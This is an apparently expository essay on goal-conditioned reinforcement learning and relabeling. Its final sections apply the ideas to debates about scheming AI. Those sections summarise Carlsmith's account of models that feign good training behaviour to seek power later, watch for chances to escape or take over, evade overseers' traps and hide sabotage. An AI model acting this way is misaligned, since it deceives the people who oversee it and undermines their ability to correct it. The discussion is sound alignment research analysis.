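The result depends on the default policy's inputs. If it observes a box as well as the robot's body, it can learn to walk towards the box, and more of the agent's behaviour looks shared across goals. If it observes everything, including the goal, it can copy the agent exactly, and the distance between them falls to zero. The penalty also makes the agent behave more like the default policy. To measure a policy that trained without the penalty, we have to freeze it, then train the default policy to imitate it.

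### What an action needs to know about the goal

A policy may receive far more information about its goal than it needs to choose actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. There may be millions of possible goals, but until the agent reaches its goal, it only needs to know which side the goal is on, which is 1 bit.

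That bit is easy to lose. The distance to the goal is enough to calculate the value of the agent's position exactly, but a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are the same distance away. An agent that knows only the distance can therefore predict how long a good journey would take without knowing which way to go. Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding $Z$ of the goal action-sufficient if

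$$I(A;G\mid S,Z) = 0,$$

where $A$ is the optimal action. In other words, once we know the state and the encoding, the full goal tells us nothing more about what to do. They prove that a policy's average divergence from the optimal one is the sum of this quantity and a modelling error. More training can reduce the modelling error, but it can't recover information that the encoding has discarded.

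The test used simulated robots that move cubes, with an oracle supplying perfect intermediate goals. Policies that used an encoding learned from values succeeded much less often than policies that learned their own encoding while learning to act. The value estimates mostly rose along optimal routes, as they should, so they did not cause the gap.

Distances can be enough if there are more of them. Park and colleagues represent a goal by its distance from every state and prove that this representation is enough for an optimal policy. On the number line, the agent could compare the goal's distances from the two positions next to its own and move to the one nearer the goal.

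### Learning one more goal

The most practical of the five measures is how much experience the policy needs to learn a goal withheld from training, compared with a fresh policy. In the maze, suppose the new goal is an unfamiliar name for one of the exits. An agent that can already handle the corridors can try the exits one at a time and will find the right one in 8.5 attempts on average. In a real example, the universal value function approximator reduced the experience needed for new goals a hundredfold.

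Galashov and colleagues taught the four-legged robot to move a box to one target and then walk to another. Reusing default policies from simpler tasks considerably sped up learning. A default policy from a box-moving task helped more than one from walking to targets, and one that also received information about the box as input helped most. Some of the reusable skill was therefore specific to moving boxes and would be of little use for goals that involve only walking.

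A policy can also have every skill that a new goal requires and still fail. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on tasks such as putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate. The policies often did well on the combinations they had practised but struggled with new ones, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate, partly because they inferred the task from the camera image and repeated a familiar combination. Some of the experience needed to learn a new goal therefore goes into connecting the instruction with skills the policy already has. The amount needed also depends on how well the agent explores, so a reduction in it isn't a pure measure of shared skill.

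### Robots that can guess their instructions

In several recent tests, the robot's task could be inferred from the scene alone. Doing nearly as well without the instruction as with it therefore doesn't show that nearly all of the robot's skill is goal-independent.

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for robot arms that follow written instructions, with four groups of ten tasks. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on camera images alone and compared it with one that also received instructions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested already trained policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, with the instruction left blank.

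| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only | OpenVLA-OFT, normal instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, blank instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 96% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 91.2% | – |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.8% | 12% |

In the first three groups, each scene belongs to one task, so the policy can learn which task goes with which scene. The ten tasks in the Goal group share a scene, and the policy trained on images alone succeeded at them 9.8% of the time. This is about what we would expect from a policy that competently performs one of the ten tasks without being told which one to do, just as the goal-blind agent in the maze reaches the right exit one time in 16.

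Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with the inequality

$$I(\ell;a\mid v) \leq H(\ell\mid v),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ the action and $v$ the image. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If the scene reveals the task, this is zero, so the actions carry no additional information about the instruction, however well the policy understands language. On RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the policy trained on images alone scored 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for the one with instructions. The small difference says little about shared skill because the training and test scenes were so similar.

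A goal-blind policy might even score highly without any skill that its tasks share. It could memorise ten separate movements and use the scene to choose among them. Some experiments suggest such memorisation. When *LIBERO-PRO*, a 2025 study of LIBERO policies, removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place. When Grant and colleagues moved a basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put a can of soup on the floor instead of in the basket.

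Blank instructions are also hard to interpret, because a policy may do badly simply because it has never seen one. Another policy that Grant and colleagues tested, $\pi_{0.5}$, fell from 92% to 22% on the Object tasks when they left the instruction blank, although images alone are enough to learn those tasks. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) therefore replaces the instruction with a wrong one and calculates

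$$\frac{\text{success with the correct instruction} - \text{success with a wrong one}}{\text{success with the correct instruction}}.$$

This measure resembles goal sensitivity, except that the replacement instruction is always wrong and the result is the share of the policy's success that is lost. For OpenVLA-OFT, it was 100% on the Goal tasks and 2% on the Object tasks, where the robot still fetched the original target 96% of the time when the instruction named a different object. The measure is an upper limit on how much the policy needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that would have succeeded without one.

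These results depend on both the benchmark and how the policy was built and trained. A poor benchmark lets a policy ignore its instructions, but the original OpenVLA needed the instruction for 97–100% of its success in every group, even where the scene revealed the task.

Earlier tests suggested that policies ignore language more broadly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a policy given a string of random letters moved almost exactly as it did with the real instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions did much worse only on the Long tasks, and concludes that it behaves as if it ignores language. This is hard to reconcile with the 12% that Grant and colleagues found on the Goal tasks, where the starting scene doesn't identify the task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) supports the narrower conclusion. One policy's success on the Goal tasks fell from 97.9% to between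 6% and 15% when its instructions were in languages other than English. On the Object tasks, it still succeeded at least 73% of the time in every language.

### Changing the instruction midway

A scene that allows several tasks becomes less ambiguous once the robot starts moving. If the gripper is next to a bowl, the task in the training data was almost certainly to pick up that bowl. Changing the instruction at that moment tests whether the robot follows the new instruction or goes on to pick up the bowl.

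*DeRail* (2026) applies this test to five robot policies using the LIBERO Goal tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task 90% of the time when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but only 34% when it changed after 25. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 41% to 12%. The test discarded any actions the policy had already planned, so leftover plans don't explain the failures. Even a policy with extra training on the instruction "remain still" often kept reaching for a nearby object when that instruction was given partway through.

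This pattern fits the explanation in *ReSteer* (2026) that early positions are compatible with several tasks, while later ones, such as holding an object, commit the robot to one. But the robot can also fail to respond to a new instruction when it could still change course. In *Causeway* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues gave policies two different instructions in the same situation and compared the resulting movements. The difference shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred as the gripper approached an object. The researchers could still make the policies move towards the new target by adjusting their internal activity, so the difference didn't shrink only because the best movements had become similar.

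The actions contain little goal information in these situations, as in the maze's corridors, but for a different reason. In a corridor, moving forward is right for every goal, whereas a robot beside the bowl should move away if it has just been told to turn on the stove. Averaging goal information over ordinary attempts can't distinguish these cases, because the robot is almost never beside the bowl with that instruction. To tell them apart, we have to put the robot beside the bowl, change the instruction and score the robot on the new task.

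Wang and colleagues did this systematically with OpenVLA-OFT. They stopped the robot at different points in each task, gave it each of the ten instructions, and recorded whether it reached the right object. From the starting position, it could follow all ten. By the last point they tested in each of the four bowl tasks, it could still follow all four bowl instructions but had lost most of the others. The four bowl goals shared the skill of reaching for the bowl, but doing so made the other goals harder to reach. In one task, the robot could follow only two instructions partway through but four later on, so the robot's position mattered rather than the time elapsed.

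The robot still had the skills for the other tasks. When Wang and colleagues placed the gripper in a position from demonstrations of the new task, the policy usually succeeded about as often as from a normal start, provided the earlier task had not rearranged the scene. Their method adjusts the policy's internal activity to steer the robot back to such a position, then lets the policy finish the task unaided. Across three policies and 71 pairs of tasks, this raised the success rate from 3–26% to 47–65% after a change of instruction.

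## What the size of a relabeling gain shows

Experience gathered for one goal often greatly speeds up learning about others, but it doesn't follow that the agent is learning things that serve all of them, or that most of its skill is goal-independent. A relabeling gain is therefore no substitute for measuring goal-independent skill directly, though it is easier to find. Most papers on relabeling report one, while direct measurement takes extra experiments, such as running a policy without its goal or changing the instruction halfway.

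### A panel of lamps

Suppose an agent has a panel of 100 buttons and 100 lamps. Each button lights one lamp, but the agent doesn't know which. In each attempt, the commanded goal is to light a particular lamp, and the agent presses one button. For each lamp, the agent keeps a separate table of which buttons have failed and which one works.

If the agent updates only the table for the commanded lamp, it has to search from scratch for every lamp. Each search takes 50.5 presses on average, so learning all 100 lamps takes about 5,050. With an all-goals update, 100 presses are enough to learn the whole panel. The gain is about fiftyfold, yet the agent has no skill that works for even two goals, because each lamp has a different button. A policy that can't see the goal succeeds one time in 100.

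Now suppose there are only ten buttons and ten lamps, and one button lights all ten lamps while the others do nothing. All of the skill is shared, because the right action is the same for every goal.

| Panel | Shared skill | Presses without relabeling | Presses with all-goals updates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lamps, a different button for each | None | 5,050 | 100 | About 50-fold |
| 10 lamps, one master button | All | 55 | 5.5 | 10-fold |

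The panel with no shared skill has the larger gain, mainly because it has more goals. In both cases, the gain shows only that the agent can reuse its experience. For example, on Sutton and colleagues' physical robot, eight demons with separate weights learned eight goals from one stream of data in half the steps that eight separate runs would have taken.

The agent with separate tables has no component that serves every goal, even if it can be said to have learned the panel's wiring, which is the same whatever the goal. An agent that stored the wiring as a model and consulted it before each press would have such a component. But each fact about the wiring helps with only one lamp, so an agent can learn something different for each goal from the same experience.

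### How much experience many goals need

Theorists have worked out the limits of this reuse in environments small enough to list every state and action in a table. Suppose there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps in an attempt, and the agent needs a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Learning such a policy for one known reward function takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent that collected new experience for each of $N$ tasks would need $N$ times as many.

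Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can do far better. Their algorithm, UCBZero, first explores without any reward, guided only by a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Then, for each task, it starts a fresh table and runs Q-learning through the recorded transitions with that task's rewards. The tables share no entries, as with the lamps. The number of attempts it needs is at most on the order of

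$$\frac{(\log N + \iota)\,H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\iota$ is the logarithm of $SAHK/p$, $K$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 100 states, four actions, 50 steps, a million attempts and a 5% chance of failure, $\iota$ is about 27. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so the bound for 1,000 tasks is only about a quarter higher than for one.

The growth is so slow because the chance that the data badly misleads the agent about any one task shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. With a thousand tasks, the agent could be misled about any of them, but a little more data makes each such error much less likely.

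In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study a harder problem, where the data must be good enough for any reward function, even one that an adversary chooses afterwards. Their agent treats every state at every step as a goal and learns policies for reaching it. It then gathers data by following policies picked at random from this set, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans for whatever reward it receives. This takes about $S$ times as much data as learning for one reward, where $S$ is the number of states, because the agent must estimate the probability of each possible next state. For a single reward, it only needs to estimate how good the next state will be on average.

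Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two results. For $M$ rewards that the agent knows in advance, they prove that the experience needed grows with $\log M$, and that this growth is unavoidable until $\log M$ reaches about $S$. At that point the agent has enough experience to handle any reward, so adding more rewards requires no more. If every state is a goal, $M$ equals $S$, and learning to reach all of 1,000 states takes at most about seven times as much experience as learning to reach one, apart from other logarithmic factors.

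The table leaves out those factors and any terms that matter less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| What the agent prepares for | Attempts that are enough | Attempts that are necessary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ tasks, with rewards revealed after exploration | $H^5SA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | Zhang and colleagues |
| $M$ known rewards | $SAH^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^3\min(\log M, S)/\varepsilon^2$ | Chen and Zhang |
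| Any reward | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | Jin and colleagues |

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) has since raised the lower bound for any reward to $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which the best known algorithm matches.

The omitted terms can be very large. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already proved that learning for a moderate number of rewards takes about as many samples as learning for one, but its guarantee includes an extra term of about $S^4A^4H^6/\varepsilon$. With 100 states, four actions and 50 steps, that term dominates unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-13}$. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* reduced the term to $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$, and Chen and Zhang eliminated it.

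All these guarantees cover the worst case, including environments where different goals require unrelated actions. A saving of nearly a thousandfold across 1,000 goals is therefore possible without any common skill. The proof by Jin and colleagues supports the narrower claim that an agent ready for every possible reward must have gathered enough data to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. That knowledge doesn't depend on any goal, but being ready for 1,000 goals requires less data.

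Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a theoretical foundation for methods such as Hindsight Experience Replay, but it only partly supports them. UCBZero is designed to explore everywhere, whereas a relabeling agent usually learns from whatever happens while it pursues its commanded goals. They note that data gathered for one task may leave out regions that matter for another. The theory also requires a finite number of states, which the robot arm doesn't have.

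### Four sources of a gain

When the agent uses a neural network, a relabeling gain can come from more frequent rewards, easier goals early in training, better exploration, or transfer through shared weights. Only transfer involves applying skill learned for one goal to another.

Relabeling makes rewards more frequent by design. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replayed each bit-flipping attempt a second time with its final string as the goal, at least half of the replayed attempts contained a success. Xu and colleagues trained robots with a program that discarded any group of attempts whose rewards were nearly all the same. It kept 20–40% of the groups without relabeling and 70–80% with it. The rewards also have to be right, since random ones barely helped. Relabeling only the groups in which every attempt had failed worked less well than also relabeling groups with a few successes, so the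 gain did not come only from the groups with no successes.

The implicit curriculum supplies easier goals early on. This could speed up learning even if each goal had its own network, as long as the agent's growing ability kept producing useful new data.

Relabeling also changes what the agent does next, and so what data it gathers. Xu and colleagues compared attempts at closing the microwave after 40 training steps. Without relabeling, the robot kept approaching the same mug in much the same way, while with relabeling its attempts were more varied. They showed only a sample of attempts, but a related experiment, in which they varied the amount of randomness in the robot's actions, is consistent with this. A moderate amount worked best with or without relabeling, and it helped more with relabeling.

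Transfer through shared weights occurs when training on one goal improves the network's behaviour for another. Even this transfer may not reflect goal-independent skill. For example, a single rule solves the bit-flipping puzzle, but it requires comparing the string with the goal, so a policy that isn't given the goal can't apply it.

In the more realistic microwave task, the robot at first often went for the mug when told to close the microwave. By the time it reached 94% success, it never did. The relabeled attempts included instructions about the mug, so the robot could learn that reaching for the mug belonged to a different task. The physical robot that grabbed the tape whatever the instruction had a similar problem. Part of the gain from relabeling therefore probably came from learning to tell goals apart, which increases goal sensitivity.

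We can't just add up these four contributions, because one can affect another. An early reward may improve the policy enough to reach new states. Those states supply harder goals, which then train the shared weights.

### A ratio with no upper limit

The size of a relabeling gain does not reliably show what share of a skill is common to all goals. If relabeling makes learning $r$ times faster, the obvious formula for the shared part is $1-1/r$. For the panel of 100 lamps, this formula gives 98%, although the true share is zero.

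The formula gets worse as the baseline gets weaker. In the bit-flipping puzzle, an attempt of $n$ random flips can visit at most $n$ of the $2^n$ strings, so the chance of success is at most about one in 630 with 13 bits and one in 27 billion with 40. The wait for a first success is therefore more than 40 million times longer with 40 bits, although the agent has to learn the same rule. If the agent never succeeds without relabeling, the ratio is infinite and the formula gives a share of 100%, even though a goal-blind policy is almost useless in this puzzle.

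The size of the ratio also depends on where we measure it. Xu and colleagues found a fivefold saving in reaching the success rate at which ordinary GRPO levelled off. For any higher success rate, the saving would have been infinite, because ordinary GRPO never got there. On the physical robot, the success rate with relabeling was about twice the rate without it after 128 attempts and two and a half times after 160.

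Comparing a policy with its own starting point causes a similar problem. In simulation, Xu and colleagues divide the current success rate by the initial one and subtract 1. A rise from 2% to 20% scores 9, while a rise from 40% to 80% scores 1. The measure is undefined when the initial rate is zero, so they report raw rates for the physical robot. Raw success rates throughout training are the safest way to report a gain, although they don't identify its source either.

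### One hard goal or several

If different goals require some of the same skills, we might expect an agent to learn faster when it pursues several of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues found this for the robot arm, but Liu and colleagues found that learning was faster when they commanded a single hard goal in every attempt than when they commanded several.

The easier goals in their comparison shared skills with the hard one. To put a lid on a box, for example, the arm must first reach the lid and grasp it. Yet agents that also pursued easier goals ended with lower success rates. The agents that pursued only the hard goal still learned the skills in order, first moving the gripper, then nudging the object, then picking it up. Extra goals can therefore slow learning even when the goals share a lot of skill, so the effect of adding them doesn't measure shared skill.

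Training the policy on many goals helped when the agent pursued only the hard goal while gathering data. But when the agent pursued goals of varying difficulty, Liu and colleagues found that the policy did slightly better when trained on the hard goal alone. So the value of training on many goals depended on how the agent gathered its data, even on the same task.

Their result depends heavily on the algorithm. With the same single goal, a standard algorithm with hindsight relabeling rarely succeeded. Contrastive learning also lost its advantage when one network processed the state, action and goal together, instead of comparing separate representations of them. This fits Bastankhah and colleagues' later explanation that those representations guide exploration.

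Andrychowicz and colleagues' advice to pursue several goals therefore still looks sound for ordinary relabeling. The newer result shows that some algorithms don't need easier goals, at least when the hard goal is reachable. When Liu and colleagues told an agent to reach an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal and get stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

### Ant mazes and Craftax

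A large relabeling gain can even be a sign that goals have little in common. Suppose the agent with the master button now has one network for all the lamps, and the network generalises perfectly. Once the agent has found the button for one lamp, it can use the button for the other nine without relabeling, so the gain disappears. On the panel where every lamp has its own button, sharing a network doesn't help, and the gain is still about fiftyfold.

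This may be why Matthews and colleagues found that all-goals updates had a large advantage in the full game of Craftax but none over hindsight relabeling in the larger ant maze. If they are right that the hard part of the maze is learning to walk, the ant can learn most of what it needs while pursuing any target, and updates for other targets add little. In Craftax, finding coal and growing a plant require different skills. Treating a larger gain as a sign of more shared skill would then wrongly rank Craftax above the ant maze.

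The difference between the Craftax and ant results could have other explanations. On the ant task, the strongest competing methods already used hindsight relabeling or contrastive learning, which also trains on many goals. Matthews and colleagues tuned their method for Craftax but not for the ant. Their network also treats goals as an unordered list, so it isn't built to exploit the similarity between routes to neighbouring points in a maze. If the need to learn to walk hides the advantage of all-goals updates, an ant that can already walk should benefit more from them.

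### An experiment that would isolate transfer

To isolate transfer, researchers would need to vary relabeling and weight sharing independently. They would run four versions of the experiment, with relabeling on or off and either one shared network or a separate network for each goal.

All four versions should learn from the same fixed recordings, so that none can benefit from better exploration and the achieved goals can't get harder as the agent improves. Each separate network should be as large as the shared one, and every goal should get the same number of updates. The researchers should also withhold some goals from training, both as commanded goals and as replacements. Afterwards, each version trains briefly on the same small set of recordings for each withheld goal. The versions with separate networks start a fresh network for each of these goals.

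The success rates below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Relabeling | Networks | Success on practised goals | Success on withheld goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Separate | 20% | 5% |
| On | Separate | 60% | 5% |
| Off | Shared | 35% | 15% |
| On | Shared | 80% | 45% |

Most papers compare training with and without relabeling only on a shared network. On practised goals, that comparison gives a gain of 45 points. But relabeling also adds 40 points when each goal has its own network, where transfer between goals is impossible. Reusing data could therefore account for nearly all of the 45-point gain.

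On the withheld goals, relabeling can't help separate networks, because each goal starts with a fresh network. Their equal scores of 5% with and without relabeling confirm that the comparison is fair. With a shared network, relabeling raises success on these goals from 15% to 45%. In this invented case, the gain on practised goals is mostly data reuse, but the network has also learned a lot of skill that transfers to new goals, and neither result could be inferred from the other.

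Differences between success rates need careful interpretation, because a version that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points. Transfer to a withheld goal might come from a general rule for using the goal, as in bit-flipping, rather than from goal-independent skill. Giving the trained policy the wrong goal would help distinguish the two.

Researchers could measure exploration in a further experiment by letting one agent gather data with relabeling and another without it, then training two identical new agents, one on each dataset. Any difference between the new agents would come from the data.

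### What the nearest studies support

The closest studies each included only part of this experiment. They show that agents can benefit from reusing data without sharing weights and from transfer through shared weights, but they don't show how much each effect contributes to a typical gain.

Matthews and colleagues varied how many goals each transition trained, but their all-goals network shared every layer except the last. They didn't test separate networks for each goal, and each agent gathered its own data. Veeriah and colleagues' agents succeeded on withheld goals, which is good evidence of transfer. But those agents also used one network for all goals, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done on practised goals without transfer.

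Kalashnikov and colleagues came closest to the full design, because they varied both data sharing and weight sharing on fixed recordings, though in separate experiments. Their 12-task network outperformed the two-task one, which supports transfer through the weights, but they reported this comparison for only two tasks and didn't withhold any tasks.

The microwave task of Xu and colleagues provides the most striking evidence that relabeling itself can cause transfer. The relabeled and ordinary versions used the same kind of shared network, but each gathered its own data, so exploration could account for much of the difference. Their test on eight instructions with new tasks and scenes only partly avoids this problem, because the policies had still trained on different data. The test was also small. Relabeling won five of the six comparisons that weren't ties, but a result at least that good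 would occur about 11% of the time if relabeling made no difference.

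## What this means for arguments about AI systems with hidden goals

A model could behave well in training because doing so improves its chances of achieving some other aim later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it understands its training process and tries to score well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

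One reason to doubt that training would produce schemers is that a hidden goal takes up parameters, and reasoning about it takes up computation, both of which the model could have used to do its task better. Since training favours whatever scores best, it should tend to remove the hidden goal. This argument is weaker if most of the model's skills are useful for any goal, because a schemer could then pursue its own aims with few extra resources instead of needing a second set of abilities.

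### What a hidden goal costs

Suppose that in the maze with 16 exits, the 18 corridor steps on each route form three stretches of six: one before the first junction, one between the junctions and one after the second. The whole maze then has 21 stretches and 126 corridor positions. An agent that has trained for every exit has learned the right move at all these positions. To head secretly for exit 7 when nobody is watching, it needs only the exit's number, which takes 4 bits, and a way to tell when nobody is watching.

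An agent trained to reach a single exit has learned only 18 of the 126 positions. If exit 7 lies beyond a different turn at the first junction, the agent has learned only the first six positions on the way there and would have to learn another 12 and two new turns. If it had learned a general rule for following corridors, it would only have to learn the turns. So a hidden goal takes little extra training when the agent already has the skills it requires, either because the training goals covered them or because the agent learned rules that carry over.

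Shared skill reduces what a schemer has to store, but the schemer still has to do extra thinking. Carlsmith points out that a schemer must work out that scoring well serves its goal, and keep checking whether it could now escape or take over, while avoiding traps its overseers have set. If it also sabotages its work while still under human control, it has to hide the sabotage and keep its story consistent. A capable model may already be able to do all this, but doing it takes computation.

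Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning takes. If a model performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and uses ten of them to conclude that it should score well, that reasoning takes at least 0.1% of the sequential computation available for the task. But a schemer may also save some parameters, because almost any goal will do, so it can have a simple one. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%, and concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the savings from a simpler goal.

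The two percentages measure different resources, so the comparison is only suggestive, and Carlsmith calls it "very initial and hazy". A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion and reuse it. If a model writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, ten more steps would add a negligible amount of computation, although overseers might read them.

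It's also unclear whether training would remove such a small amount of extra reasoning. It might do so because the reasoning lowers the model's score, or because training favours quicker computation even between models with equal scores. If both pressures are weak, the hidden goal can survive. A schemer's goal is also its reason for behaving well, so removing the goal without supplying another motive would lower the score. Developers could strengthen the pressure against the extra reasoning by giving models less time, making them plan in readable text, and setting traps that take more thought to detect.

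### An engine with a goal slot

Much of the debate about scheming assumes that a model's goal is separable from its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan. On this view, if training changes the goal, the model immediately starts pursuing the new one with no loss of skill. Nearly all competence would then be goal-independent, and a schemer should perform almost as well as an honest model.

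Carlsmith describes this picture but doubts that it fits neural networks or people. Carlsmith calls the alternative "messy" goal-directedness, in which behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and goals are hard to distinguish from abilities. A trader with good instincts for the bond market will often outperform one who reasons about every trade, but those instincts would fail in another market.

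Carlsmith gives the example of a factory farm that hires two equally intelligent and fit workers. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals less roughly and be distracted by his horror. Bob's compassion affects both what he wants and how well he works, so having a reason to do the job doesn't remove his disadvantage. A schemer might have the same disadvantage against a model whose habits all suit the training task.

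If a network's goals and skills are tangled together, schemers would also be harder to create. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family could make them care mainly about the distant future. It probably couldn't, because their habits of attention and much else would have to change too.

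But human abilities partly answer these reservations. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, often doing a decent job on the first attempt. Carlsmith expects AI systems that match people on a wide range of tasks to have a similarly reusable ability. Spies can also do well for years in governments they despise. Carlsmith therefore sees a spectrum between the clean picture and the messy one, with humans somewhere in the middle.

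### Why generality might be too expensive

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) draw on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that keeping goals fully separate from abilities takes a lot of resources.

A planner with a model of the world and a reward function separates skill from goals most cleanly. To give it a new goal, a programmer only has to replace the reward function. But the planner has to search for a good plan every time it acts. In the maze, an exhaustive search would compare about a trillion sequences of actions. Training can instead compress the results of planning into a policy, which picks each action without searching. The policy is much faster, but it may be useless for a different goal.

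Millidge argues that a fully general agent has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal, in case another goal needs it. It also can't exploit the special structure of one problem, or store ready-made solutions to situations that recur in one task. An agent that needs to do only a few things well can therefore use far fewer resources, so Millidge concludes that we shouldn't expect full separation by default.

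This argument concerns whether a finished agent can switch between goals. It doesn't settle whether developers could have trained an equally capable agent for a different goal from the start. It also sets a higher standard than scheming requires, because a schemer needs only abilities that serve both its training tasks and its own aim, not every possible goal. If the aim is to gain power, then planning, persuasion and programming would help with both.

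Belrose and Pope use the argument to challenge one case for expecting schemers, the counting argument. In its simplest form, the counting argument is that very many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well for honest reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since far more functions do that than generalise. In practice, networks usually generalise. Counting possibilities is informative only if there is reason to think they are about equally likely.

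A defender could answer that if a model's goal explains the rest of its behaviour, perhaps we should spread our probability evenly over goals, even though we shouldn't do so over behaviours. This answer works only if training creates a goal slot, a part of the model that holds its goal and explains everything else it does. Belrose and Pope use Millidge's argument to deny that it will. They think a model's goal is a convenient summary of habits it has learned, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

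They also argue that a slot might not matter much even if it existed. Imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough proposals, it might pick one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. That plan would exploit quirks of the classifier, but the system would have no tendency to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. So a search with an explicit objective need not pursue that objective coherently in the world. But this classifier learned only from ordinary medical plans, and a model with broad knowledge of the consequences of its actions might search quite differently.

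Belrose later explained that the argument against goal slots was a fallback, which anyone who already rejects the counting argument doesn't need. Showing that networks have goal slots would not be enough to support the counting argument without a reason to treat the possible goals as about equally likely.

### Replies since 2024

Belrose and Pope support Millidge's point by observing that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. A commenter replied that the finished network may still have modules, just as animals have distinct organs even though evolution never built them from separately designed parts.

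Another reply was that a single search procedure for many problems may take fewer parameters than a separate set of habits for each. The commenter who proposed this doubted that it holds for current architectures, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. If it is right, a general planner is slower to run than a collection of habits but smaller, and training on a wider range of tasks would favour the planner.

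Commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. This counts as evidence against scheming, but Byrnes thinks the amount might be "infinitesimal". The question is what a powerful AI would do, and a powerful AI would already be able to deceive and make long-term plans, even though most possible networks can't. Since training would already have produced the ability to deceive, the only extra computation would be what it takes to use it.

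In a comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), however, Millidge expects AI systems to move from stored policies towards direct optimisation, in which they search for good actions as they go, and expects most of the danger to come from direct optimisation. The resources that generality requires may therefore be a reason to expect limited flexibility in some systems, but not a permanent barrier.

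A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, extends this argument to AI systems far beyond human ability. It argues against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes the strong version as the claim that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal need involve no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The essay accepts that an AI obsessed with paperclips is possible, but argues that it would be at a disadvantage. It would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts as its understanding of physics changed, and to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Competitors that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this.

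The essay doesn't estimate how much work the translation would take, and an AI that has mastered physics might find it trivial. Critics also objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, whereas the essay is about which minds would win a competition. Even if the essay is right, it gives little comfort about scheming, because the goals its author expects to win include gaining capability and keeping options open, which could motivate a schemer to seek power. The author says explicitly that such an AI might be dangerous and indifferent to human survival.

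### What relabeling adds to each side

Research on relabeling can't settle this debate, but it does provide some measurements of what extra goals cost.

LEO, the all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that extra goals need few extra resources. Its slowdown was 34% for 512 goals, or less than 0.1% for each extra goal. The theoretical results on reusing experience also show that extra goals need little extra experience. But they allow a separate table of values for each task, so they don't show that extra goals need little extra capacity.

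*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) also provides evidence that a trained agent can behave as if it had a goal slot. Researchers tested an agent that had learned to pursue many different goals in simulated games. They gave it one goal for the first third of an extended attempt, then replaced it with another, a change it had never encountered in training. Across 500 tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well as when they wiped its memory at the moment of the change. The old goal had no noticeable effect, though the tasks were simple and the other players did nothing.

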